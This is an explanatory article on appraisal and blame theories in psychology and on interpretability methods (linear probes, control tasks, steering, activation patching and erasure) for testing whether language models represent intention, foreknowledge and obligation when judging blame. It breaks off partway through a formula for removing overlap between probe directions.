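# Do language models represent blame and responsibility along the dimensions of appraisal theory?

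## Appraisals, responsibility and blame

Appraisal theory is a family of psychological theories according to which emotions follow from how a person judges an event. These judgments, called appraisals, include whether the event was welcome, who caused it, whether it was fair, and whether anyone can still change it. Psychologists who study blame consider similar judgments, since blaming someone also depends on who caused the harm, whether they meant to, and whether they broke a rule or neglected a duty. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can say who is to blame in a story, but it is much less clear how they reach that answer. A model might form something like an appraisal of intention or duty in its internal activity and use it to decide, or it might produce a passable answer from the wording of the story alone.

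A story from the test questions in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings, A or B, and lets a platoon leader choose which. Workers are cleaning inside A. The platoon leader and the soldier who will fire both know this, but the general does not. The platoon leader orders the soldier to strike A anyway. The soldier fires, and the strike injures the workers.

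Yu and colleagues ask how far each of the three should be held responsible and, separately, how far each should be blamed, with no, low, medium and high as the possible answers. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone wanted the workers hurt, and all three contributed to what happened, yet most readers will judge them differently. The general was ignorant, the platoon leader had a harmless alternative, and the soldier was under orders. A language model may well sort the three in the same way, but it is unclear whether it would do so on the same grounds, or whether examining its internals would show this.

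### How appraisals sort emotions

The psychologist Magda Arnold used the word "appraisal" in 1960 for the quick, intuitive evaluations by which an organism tells whether something is good or bad for it, and the term's current sense goes back to her (Ellsworth and Scherer, 2003, *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*). The idea explains why the same event can leave different people with different feelings. *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023) gives the example of losing a job. Someone who attributes the loss to their own avoidable mistakes may feel regret, someone who thinks a colleague unfairly engineered it will be angry, and someone who hated working there may be relieved.

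Theorists then tried to list the questions on which such judgments vary, which they call appraisal dimensions. In 1985 Smith and Ellsworth had people recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate each experience on eight proposed dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy (roughly, fairness) and perceived obstacles. The ratings supported six dimensions. *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) reports that pleasantness, effort, attention and certainty came out as expected, while responsibility and control combined and then split into two new dimensions. One ran from oneself to another person as the one responsible or in control, and the other from human control of any kind to impersonal circumstances. Together they cover what appraisal theorists call agency, the appraisal of who or what caused an event.

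Agency mattered most among the unpleasant emotions. Pleasantness separates joy from grief but does little to separate one bad feeling from another. Guilt and shame were associated with seeing oneself as the agent; anger, contempt and disgust with seeing someone else as the agent; and sadness with circumstances that nobody controlled. Roseman, Spindel and Jose's 1990 chart of the emotions likewise has separate regions for events caused by oneself, by other people and by circumstances.

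Ellsworth and Smith then reversed the procedure. They asked 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted a given appraisal, such as feeling that someone else was responsible, and then to rate what they had felt from 1 to 9. Anger averaged 5.80 and guilt 2.97 when another person had been responsible or in control, compared with 4.51 and 5.00 when the student had been. Sadness averaged 6.91 when events had been beyond anyone's control and 5.50 when some person had been in charge. The sadness result is the weakest, because the experiences recalled as beyond anyone's control were also more unpleasant, more important and involved more obstacles. When Ellsworth and Smith adjusted for the other appraisals, the difference in sadness was no longer significant.

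The same study suggests that responsibility is hard to measure separately from control. The two are logically distinct, since a driver who forgets to set the brakes on a San Francisco hill is responsible for a situation that is soon out of the driver's control. Yet the students' ratings of responsibility, control and unfairness all collapsed into one dimension of agency. One exception was guilt, which averaged 5.82 among students who recalled feeling responsible and only 4.17 among those who recalled feeling in control. Because responsibility and control mostly occur together in remembered events, it takes specially written stories to separate them.

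Klaus Scherer's version of appraisal theory, which is the most explicit about process, arranges the appraisals in time. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* (Coutinho, Gentsch and colleagues, 2018) describes his four checks, which run in a fixed order and then repeat as the situation develops. A person first checks whether the event is relevant. The second check covers the event's implications, including its likely consequences and who or what caused it. The third concerns coping, meaning whether anyone can control the event and whether the person has the power to do so. The fourth weighs the event against norms, and the textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* divides it into a check against internal standards and one against external standards. Appraisal theorists disagree about whether the order is fixed, as Ellsworth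 and Scherer acknowledge. Most theorists take appraisals to be largely automatic, so a person need not go through the checks consciously.

Coutinho and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect appraisals in EEG recordings, which is close to what researchers now attempt with language models. They tested the classifiers on people whose data had not been used in training. With signals averaged over 20 trials, the classifiers told novel from familiar pictures with 83.5% balanced accuracy and high from low power with 70.6%, where guessing gives 50%. They could not reliably detect the other three appraisals in the study (pleasantness, helpfulness to one's goals, and control). The researchers did not test causal attribution or norms.

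This work links appraisals to emotions but does not establish that appraisals precede and cause them. Roseman and colleagues point out that several investigators had related the two without claiming that one causes the other, and Ellsworth and Scherer report that many theorists regard appraisals as parts of an emotion. They add that emotions can influence appraisals, since angry people are more likely to see other people as the cause of later events. The direction of causation is also uncertain in theories of blame.

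### Cause, responsibility and blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, argue that blame is distinct from anger at another person, although the two look similar and some psychologists have defined one in terms of the other. People get angry at the weather, or at a friend without knowing why, and participants in experiments assign blame ratings to fictional characters without feeling much emotion. Blame needs a person as its target, and it needs grounds, which Malle and colleagues call warrant. People can say that an act is just wrong without explaining why, but it is socially unacceptable to say "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why." A later article, *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, traces the demand for warrant to the harm that careless blaming does to the critic, the accused and the community.

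The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) lists beliefs, desires, expectations, emotions and sanctions among the responses that make up a typical case of blame. A language model's answer of "high" or "low" corresponds at most to the judgment involved in blame, so "blame" here means a judgment that morally criticizes an agent for a bad outcome, made after the observer has weighed excuses and justifications.

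Yu and colleagues, following the older theories, define responsibility as the extent to which an agent is accountable for an event, given the agent's causal part in it, the agent's control and any mitigating facts such as coercion or ignorance. In this scheme, causation is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, and responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for blame. A person who breaks a vase during an epileptic seizure causes the damage but is not responsible for it. A person who injures an attacker in self-defence is responsible for the injury, because they chose to inflict it, but may deserve no blame.

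Malle and colleagues leave responsibility out of their theory because they consider it "a hopelessly equivocal concept". Researchers have used the word to mean causing something, having a duty, acting intentionally, and being a fit subject of moral judgment at all. Some experimenters told participants that moral responsibility meant how worthy of blame someone was, while others defined blame as the extent to which someone should be held morally responsible. The distinction matters because ratings of responsibility respond less than ratings of blame to changes in intention, foreseeability and justification. A study that asks only about responsibility may therefore miss the effects of the facts that excuses and justifications depend on, which is a good reason to ask about both and define each term.

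Blame also differs from the judgment that an act was wrong, which is about the act and the norm it broke. People can judge an act wrong without blaming the person who did it. For example, someone may believe that lying is always wrong and still not blame a person who lied to spare a friend's feelings.

### Weiner, Shaver and the path model

Three theories have most influenced research on judgments of responsibility and blame. Each describes questions that an observer answers, in order, before deciding whether to blame someone for a bad event.

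Bernard Weiner's account centres on controllability. The observer first decides whether the outcome came from the person or from the situation. If it came from the person, the observer considers whether the person could have controlled the cause, then takes mitigating circumstances into account before assigning responsibility. Malle and colleagues illustrate this with findings on obesity. People do not blame someone for obesity caused by an uncontrollable medical condition. But if a change of diet would help, they may blame the person for not trying it, even though the condition itself is still uncontrollable.

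Kelly Shaver's 1985 theory puts more weight on the agent's mental state. The observer first distinguishes human agency from impersonal causes. If a person was involved, the observer considers whether they foresaw the outcome, intended it, and acted voluntarily or under coercion. The observer then considers excuses and justifications, which can reduce blame even where responsibility remains. Someone making an excuse denies or weakens one of the conditions for responsibility, for example by saying they could not have known. Someone offering a justification accepts responsibility but gives a good enough reason for what they did. The theory treats coercion as a separate question, which will matter for the soldier.

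In the path model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, the process of blaming begins when an observer notices that an event has violated a norm. The observer then looks for an agent who caused the event. If there is no agent, the observer may feel anger or sadness but does not blame anyone. If there is one, the observer considers whether the agent caused the event intentionally, and the answer determines what the observer considers next.

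If the observer judges that the agent acted intentionally, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Blame is greatest when the reasons do not justify the act and slight when they do. For example, greed and revenge increase blame, while self-defence or the prevention of a greater harm may remove most of it. If the agent did not act intentionally, there are no reasons to weigh, so the observer considers whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event, and then whether the agent had the capacity to. Capacity means being able to foresee the event and being physically able to stop it. Later work on language models treats these as two separate dimensions, foreknowledge and controllability.

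Observers do not have to work through every step. A phrase such as "he forgot his wife's birthday" settles two steps at once, since forgetting is unintentional and husbands are expected to remember. Someone who sees a teenager bump into a passer-by, hold a wallet for a moment and run off will assume that the act was intentional and had no good reason. Malle and colleagues use such cases to explain that moral judgment often feels immediate because the relevant facts are already in the description.

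### The strike, agent by agent

In the artillery story, the broken norm is clearly that soldiers on an exercise should not injure workers. The model then has to go through the three agents one at a time.

The general's causal role is indirect, since two other people came between the order and the shell, but in the path model even a modest causal contribution is enough to raise the question of intention. The general intended a strike on an abandoned building and did not intend to injure anyone, so the next questions are about obligation and capacity. A commander who orders live fire presumably has a duty to make sure the target is empty, and Malle and colleagues cite research from 1986 in which people in higher positions had stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and received more blame when these occurred. Capacity is harder to judge. The general was physically able to name building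 B instead, but it is unclear from the story whether the general could have found out about the workers. Observers who think a routine check would have revealed the workers will blame the general for not making one, while those who think no reasonable check would have revealed them have little reason to blame the general.

The first difficulty with the platoon leader is deciding which event was intended. The platoon leader deliberately ordered fire on A, knowing that people were inside. If the event is "ordering fire on an occupied building", it was intentional, and blame depends on the platoon leader's reasons. The story gives none, and B was available and empty. If the event is "injuring the workers", the platoon leader may only have foreseen it and gone ahead anyway. Blame then depends on obligation and capacity, and the platoon leader had both in full: a duty not to endanger the workers,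 knowledge that they were there, and a free choice of the other building. Blame is high either way. In practice many observers would treat the case as intentional, because people tend to call a harmful side effect intentional when the agent foresaw it and did not care (the Knobe effect).

The soldier is the hard case. The soldier fired on purpose and knew about the workers. If the event is the act of firing, blame depends on whether "I was ordered to" counts as a justifying reason. According to Malle and colleagues, that depends on communal and legal norms, the observer's ideology, and the agent's status and role. Two observers can therefore agree about every fact in the story and still disagree about how much to blame the soldier. If the event is the injury, the observer needs to know whether a soldier in that position had a duty to refuse or speak up, and whether refusing was a practical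 option. The path model has no separate component for acting under orders, so the order has to be treated as a reason or as a limit on what the soldier was able to do.

Controllability, the main factor in Weiner's theory, hardly separates the general from the platoon leader if it means practical control, because either could have directed the fire at B. They differ in knowledge, which Weiner's theory would have to treat as a mitigating circumstance. Shaver's theory directly separates the general from the platoon leader by foresight, and the platoon leader from the soldier by coercion. All three theories would probably rank the platoon leader highest, so the same ranking from a person or a language model is weak evidence about which theory describes how the ranking came about.

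### A sum or a branching path

What is at stake between these theories is easier to see with a little arithmetic. The simplest way to combine appraisals is to give each a score from 0 to 1, multiply it by a weight and add up the results:

blame = w₁ × intention + w₂ × voluntariness + w₃ × foreknowledge + w₄ × controllability + w₅ × obligation

On this picture the order of the questions makes no difference, and an extra unit of obligation adds the same amount of blame whatever the other answers are. None of the theorists writes down exactly this sum, although Malle and colleagues do contrast their own account with models in which observers weigh all the criteria at once. Weiner and Shaver each describe an order, but it is largely a single line of questions. The path model has a fork in it. They give no formula, but a rough version would be:

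if the agent brought the event about intentionally, blame = 1 − justification
if not, blame = obligation × capacity

The sum and the branching version give different scores to someone who contributed to a harm unintentionally, foresaw it, could have prevented it and acted freely, but had no duty to prevent it. With five equal weights, the sum is 0.6 out of 1. The branching version gives 0, because the other factors don't count without a duty when the harm was unintended. Adding a duty raises the sum to 0.8 and the branching score to 1. If the person caused the harm on purpose, adding a duty still raises the sum but doesn't change the branching score. Distinguishing the two accounts therefore requires varying one factor at different settings of another, because both predict that each factor raises blame on average in most collections of stories.

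Malle and colleagues report experiments from their own laboratory in support of the fork. In one design, participants read about a bad event and could ask any questions before deciding who was to blame. They mostly asked about causes first, about intention once they knew that a person was the cause, and about reasons once they knew the act was intentional. When the event was unintentional, they asked about prevention, but also about background details and other people who might have been involved, so the results fit that side of the fork less closely. In another design, the experimenters offered pieces of information, and participants accepted the predicted kind fastest and most often, even with only two seconds to decide.

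A further experiment tested what happens when people have to change branch. Participants read a sentence such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and gave a blame rating. They then learned a new fact. If it was about prevention, it fitted the branch they were already on. If it gave Eric's reason for breaking the arm, they had to change their minds about intention and switch branches, and they took longer to revise their ratings. The delay remained in a follow-up where the branch-changing stories were far more common than the others and so should no longer have been surprising. A model that simply adds up the factors in blame does not obviously explain this delay.

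The evidence so far covers less than the theory does. The order in which people ask for facts may differ from the order in which they combine facts they already have, and Malle and colleagues say that the more implicit levels of processing need further study, for instance by eye-tracking. Direct evidence on obligation is sparse because most experiments use agents who obviously had an obligation. Spellman argues in a reply to their article, *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, that blame and causal reasoning may influence each other repeatedly. Any one-way order would then be at best a simplification.

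Scherer's appraisal theory puts the check against norms last, after cause and coping, whereas the path model starts from a violated norm. The two may not contradict each other, since an emotion can begin with any event that matters to a person and blame cannot. Still, two theories may share almost all their dimensions and disagree about how those dimensions fit together. Yu and colleagues expect more intention, foreknowledge, control, freedom or duty to go with more blame when other things are comparable, but they call these expectations "conditional tendencies, not universal additive rules".

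### The objection that blame comes first

In every theory so far, the observer settles the facts and then blames. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) calls such theories "blame-late" and contrasts them with "blame-early" theories, in which the observer blames first and then considers the facts. The leading blame-early theory is Mark Alicke's culpable control model. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) describes blame as a hypothesis that forms the moment someone sees a harmful or offensive act. Evidence about control and intention can still overturn it, and often does, as when a branch swings back into a hiker's face and the hiker forgives the person in front. But when the first reaction is strong, observers distort the evidence to fit it, which Alicke and colleagues call "blame validation".

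Their best-known experiment concerns a driver who causes an accident while speeding home to hide either a vial of cocaine or an anniversary present. The speed and circumstances are the same in both versions, yet participants judged the driver with the cocaine to be more of a cause of the accident. In a more recent study, a journalist named Joan slips a sedative into a friend's drink before the friend's job interview. She hopes either to calm her friend for an interviewer who likes calm people or to ruin her chances with one who prefers energy. The friend has an allergic reaction that Joan could not have foreseen. Participants attributed more intent and more blame to the malicious Joan for the illness, although she didn't intend it in either version.

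Malle and colleagues argued in 2014 that what looks like bias in the earlier experiments may be reasonable inference. A man rushing to hide drugs may also be driving more carelessly than a man hiding a present, and the experimenters did not measure whether participants thought so. They also cite a meta-analysis in which the severity of an outcome correlated only weakly with judgments, at 0.08 for responsibility and 0.17 for blame. In studies where a homeowner shoots a presumed intruder, participants blamed the homeowner less if the victim turned out to be a dangerous criminal. But if the victim was his daughter's boyfriend, they typically blamed him no more than did a control group that learned nothing about the victim. A desire to blame should have made them blame him more than the control group did. Malle and colleagues' own studies of revised judgments also support their argument, because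 people lowered their blame on hearing mitigating facts as readily as they raised it on hearing aggravating ones.

This reply works fairly well for the cocaine study but is less convincing for Joan's case, where it is hard to see what her motive could reveal about an allergy nobody knew of. The blame-early account also has a gap, as Alicke and colleagues admit. If distorted appraisals produce the extra blame, they should statistically mediate the effect of the agent's bad character on blame, but they do so only sometimes, with no consistent pattern. In some cases, people may adjust their account of the facts only when an experimenter asks for it, after they have already assigned blame.

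Stories and rating scales may not be able to resolve this dispute, because participants in such experiments treat almost any detail as a clue to someone's state of mind. Malle and colleagues call them "inferentially hyperactive". The dispute also affects how to interpret findings about language models. Suppose a model's internal activity contains a readable pattern for intention that is strong whenever the model blames someone severely. One would expect this if the appraisal leads to the verdict, but equally if the verdict, or a general sense that the agent is bad, influences the appraisal.

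### Where to look in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every list using the lists for earlier tokens, so the numbers at the word "soldier" can come to reflect the soldier's orders or knowledge if the story has already mentioned them. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state at the end of the text to calculate how likely each possible next token is, and this calculation produces an answer such as "high" or "low". If a model represents an agent's foreknowledge, something in its hidden states should vary with it. Researchers look for such a pattern with a linear probe, a weighted sum trained to predict a label from a hidden state. They test whether the pattern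 influences the verdict by steering, which means adding chosen numbers to the hidden state while the model is running and checking whether the verdict changes.

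## When a model counts as representing an appraisal

Suppose a linear probe can tell from a model's hidden states whether the soldier in the artillery story had a duty to refuse the order. It would be natural to conclude that the model judges the soldier's duty and assigns blame accordingly. But that conclusion depends on four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. A probe can decode the soldier's duty from the hidden states.
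2. What the probe decodes is more than the wording of the story.
3. Changing the hidden states along the decoded pattern changes the verdict.
4. The verdict changes because the pattern carries duty, and not something that usually accompanies duty, such as the verdict itself.

### Decoding an appraisal

Call the hidden state h. A linear probe has a list of weights w, as long as h, and one extra number b. It calculates

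p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With h = (2, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the total is 1 and p is 0.73, so the probe puts the chance that the soldier had a duty at 73%. Real hidden states are much longer, with 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. Researchers fit w and b to labelled stories and leave the language model itself unchanged. For appraisals that people have rated on a scale, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, drop σ and fit the weighted sum to the ratings directly.

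Ordinary accuracy can overstate how well a probe works. If 90 of 100 agents in a test set acted intentionally, a probe that always outputs "yes" is right 90% of the time. Yu and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages the probe's success rates on the true "yes" cases and the true "no" cases. The same probe then scores (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, no better than guessing. For their constructed stories, they also test each probe on a type of scenario absent from its training data, so recognizing a familiar plot does not help.

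Another check is to shuffle the labels of the training stories, fit the probe again and test it on new stories with their real labels. The score should fall to about 50%. If it stays higher, something other than the link between hidden states and labels is raising it. But this check doesn't measure how much a probe can memorize, because memorizing random labels doesn't help it classify new stories.

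In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) directly measured how well probes memorize. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5.

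Without the control scores, the two probes look equally good. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone can mislead in the same way. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

In stories about blame, a probe is more likely to rely on roles than on individual words. Subordinates are often under orders, so a probe for voluntariness might only be detecting subordinates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem with probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels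 only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The equivalent control for blame would shuffle obligation labels among soldiers and, separately, among generals.

Not everyone accepts control tasks as a measure of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a different kind of probe, which reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. That result would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper questions whether the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels, since hidden states that make each word's identity easy to read would also contribute.

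A probe can also have high selectivity without detecting an appraisal. A probe for intention that responds to the word "deliberately" would have high selectivity, since it has memorized nothing arbitrary, but it would be detecting a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which goes too far for appraisals. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is available. The model may never use it, as researchers have found for moral framing in pretrained models.

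### Why a weighted sum

Linear probes suit the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. If the hypothesis is right, hidden states lie further along the direction when the concept is more strongly present, and adding the direction to them makes the model behave as if the concept were more present. The formal definition in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also requires that pushing along one concept's direction leave the probabilities of other concepts unchanged. This condition is the most in doubt for appraisals, because they tend to occur together.

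The linear representation hypothesis has a fair amount of support. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found single directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and changed the corresponding behaviour by intervening on them. But the same work concludes that the strong version, that every feature is a clean and separate direction, is "almost certainly false". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. It also points out that evidence for one feature is not evidence for another. A good direction for sentiment therefore doesn't show that there is one for obligation.

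Researchers also disagree somewhat about what the hypothesis means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If a representation stretched along one axis still counts as the same, the angle between two directions has no fixed meaning, which matters here because researchers compare appraisals by these angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing a feature linearly from being able to read it linearly. Its mathematics allows the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when both conditions hold. But a 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model stores more features than that, some must overlap, and pushing along one will push slightly along others.

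A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an appraisal. A more flexible method might detect what the probe missed, but too much flexibility makes success meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of a hypothesized algorithm and test the match by intervening. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complex. A researcher who set no limit on that complexity could appear to find the path model of blame in a language model that doesn't implement it.

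### More than the wording

The standard way to check whether a probe is detecting only wording is to train a second classifier on the text alone. Yu and colleagues use TF-IDF, which represents a text by its short strings of characters and gives more weight to strings that are frequent in that text but rare elsewhere. If this classifier can predict intention from phrases like "on purpose" as well as the probe can, the hidden states have added nothing beyond the wording. The probes beat this baseline at most layers in the three larger models but less consistently in the two smallest.

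Beating the TF-IDF baseline is a low bar. TF-IDF gives "the soldier knew and the general did not" and "the general knew and the soldier did not" the same features, apart from a few strings that span two words, although the sentences reverse who had the knowledge. A probe could therefore beat the baseline just by being sensitive to word order. The baseline also uses only the text of the story. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the hidden state just before the answer can also reflect that reasoning, which may include a sentence such as "the soldier knew about the workers". A probe at that point may only be detecting what the model has already written. It helps to run the text classifier on the written reasoning too, or to probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning exists. Yu and colleagues probed at the end of the prompt as an additional test.

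A more demanding test is to reword the story and see whether the probe's answer stays the same. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) did this for moral judgments in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of test questions with separate parts for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached 95% accuracy on virtue and 84% on utilitarianism. But when the researchers paraphrased the test scenarios, the probes' predictions for the original and paraphrased versions correlated only weakly. They concluded that the probes relied partly on the wording of the ETHICS templates.

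They had hoped to rule this out by testing each probe on the other parts of ETHICS. A deontology probe scored 0.67 on virtue, whereas a commonsense probe scored 0.51 on justice, which is about chance. They argue that probes using generic surface cues would have transferred equally well everywhere, and they still regard the uneven transfer as a robust finding. But if the virtue and deontology questions are phrased more alike than the commonsense and justice questions, surface cues would produce the same uneven pattern. Transfer between collections of stories is good evidence about meaning only if the collections' wording differs in ways unrelated to the appraisal.

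A probe for foreknowledge should therefore produce the same output when "knew that people were inside" is replaced with "was aware of the workers", and the opposite output when adding "not" reverses the fact. Passing both tests would be good evidence that the hidden states represent the fact itself, but it would not show whether the fact affects blame.

### Changing the hidden states

Steering tests for an effect directly. While the model is running, the researcher replaces a hidden state h with

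h + αv

where v is a direction of length 1 and α sets how far to push. A positive α along an obligation direction should raise blame for a harm, and a negative α should lower it. Researchers often take v from a probe's weights, but that is a further assumption. The weights that best read a concept from hidden states are not necessarily the direction along which the model would change if the concept changed.

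A big enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers compare the result with pushes of equal length in random directions. This control is fairly weak because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, with a cosine typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Random pushes therefore have little effect on whatever the model uses to choose its verdict. A probe direction with even a modest connection to the verdict will change it more than random pushes do, even if that direction has nothing to do with obligation. A direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels has much the same weakness, since nothing ties it to the verdict. Directions for other appraisals, or for the verdict itself, are stricter controls.

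Activation patching uses hidden states that the model has produced. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, saves the activity of one component, and inserts it while the model processes the second. If the model then completes the second prompt with "Paris", that component affects how the model recalls a landmark's location. For blame, the two prompts could be versions of the artillery story that differ only in whether the soldier knows about the workers. If inserting a hidden state from the "knows" version makes the verdict in the other version harsher, that hidden state carries something that affects how much the model blames the soldier.

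What it carries is harder to establish. A complete hidden state from late in the model may already contain the verdict, in which case the transplant just copies the answer. Tak and colleagues note that success at the final layers is to be expected for this reason. A more selective method is to transplant only the part along one direction v, leaving the rest of the state alone:

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

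Here h_A comes from the story in which the soldier knows and h_B from the one in which the soldier does not.

Erasure tests whether the model's verdicts depend on the pattern. Subtracting (v·h)v from h removes the component of h along v. If v stands for foreknowledge, and the model blames the platoon leader more than the general because the platoon leader knew about the workers, erasing v should bring the two verdicts closer together. If the verdicts do not move, the model may hold the same information along other directions. Makelov and colleagues also cite evidence that normally idle components can take over when researchers disable others. Even if the verdicts do move, the cause may be another appraisal whose direction overlaps with v, since erasing v also removes part of that appraisal.

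All three methods can put a model into states that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the problem with a circle. If the states that text produces fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both among them. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. They found similar drift with three common intervention methods, including simple pushes along an average difference. The drift is harmless if later layers are unaffected by it, but it can activate pathways that are normally inactive. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know how the model ordinarily reaches its verdicts, but someone who only wants to control those verdicts need not worry about how the push works, provided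 that it has no hidden side effects.

### The dispute over patched subspaces

Makelov and colleagues showed how patching along a single direction could create such a pathway and make it look like an explanation. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three internal units, with activity (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first has a weight of 0 and the second, which could affect the output, is always 0.

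Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first and second units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes the activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. Yet v has no component along the third unit, the only one that normally carries the input to the output. The patch changes the output because it takes half of the difference between the two inputs in the first unit, which the output ignores, and adds it to the second unit, which is normally inactive.

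Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over some milk, and the sentence breaks off just before the recipient's name. To choose the right continuation, "Mary", the model has to identify which name occurs twice. The researchers searched one of the model's processing layers for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But patching the layer's entire activity did not reduce the preference at all, and the reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation. They also patched along a direction in the hidden state, which accumulates the output of all earlier layers. This reduced the preference by 140.7% and flipped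 74.8% of the answers, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the same kind of removal. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching in the hidden state is less prone to the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations also fail the test for an illusion. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the third unit is the right answer. But part of that unit's direction lies in the region that doesn't affect the output, because a change in the second unit can cancel a change in the third. Patching from 5 into 1 along the whole direction gives 5. Removing the part in that region first gives only 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears and the correct explanation fails the test. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since patching along the supposedly illusory direction flipped only 4.2%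 of the answers, whereas their own method reached about 85% on another task. They see the "illusions" as simply facts about how networks distribute information.

Makelov and colleagues had partly anticipated both points. They concede that the labels in the tiny network are artificial, because rotating its units can swap the illusory and faithful directions. But they reply that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activity from different components. They also argue that a component can matter even if it doesn't flip answers by itself, since three components that each have a 46.7% effect would flip them together.

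Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot be applied mechanically, but it is still puzzling that changing one direction can change the answer when replacing the whole layer that contains it does not. Patching can still change a model's output along a direction that has little to do with how the model normally works, and steering can do so even more easily. In the tiny network, pushing the second unit up by 1 raises the output by 2, even though that unit is 0 for every possible input. Studies of appraisals mostly steer the hidden state, where Makelov and colleagues expect less trouble. These studies also usually take their directions from probes, which at least ensures that activity along the direction varies with the label. It is still worth checking that the push stays within the range that real stories produce, and that transplanting the whole hidden state at the same place also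 has an effect.

### Obligation or the verdict?

Even if a push stays within the normal range and changes the verdict, it may do so for the wrong reason. Appraisals overlap, so an obligation probe will probably pick up some intention as well. The usual remedy is to subtract from one probe's weights whatever they share with the other probes. Yu and colleagues calculate

v = w − W(WᵀW + γI)⁻¹Wᵀw

where w holds the weights of the obligation probe and the columns of W hold the weights of the other probes. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable when the other probes nearly coincide. They then rescale v to length 1. Tak and colleagues use the same formula without γ. With γ = 0 and only one other probe, of length 1, the calculation reduces to subtracting that probe's share: v = w − (w·u)u, where u is the other probe's weights.

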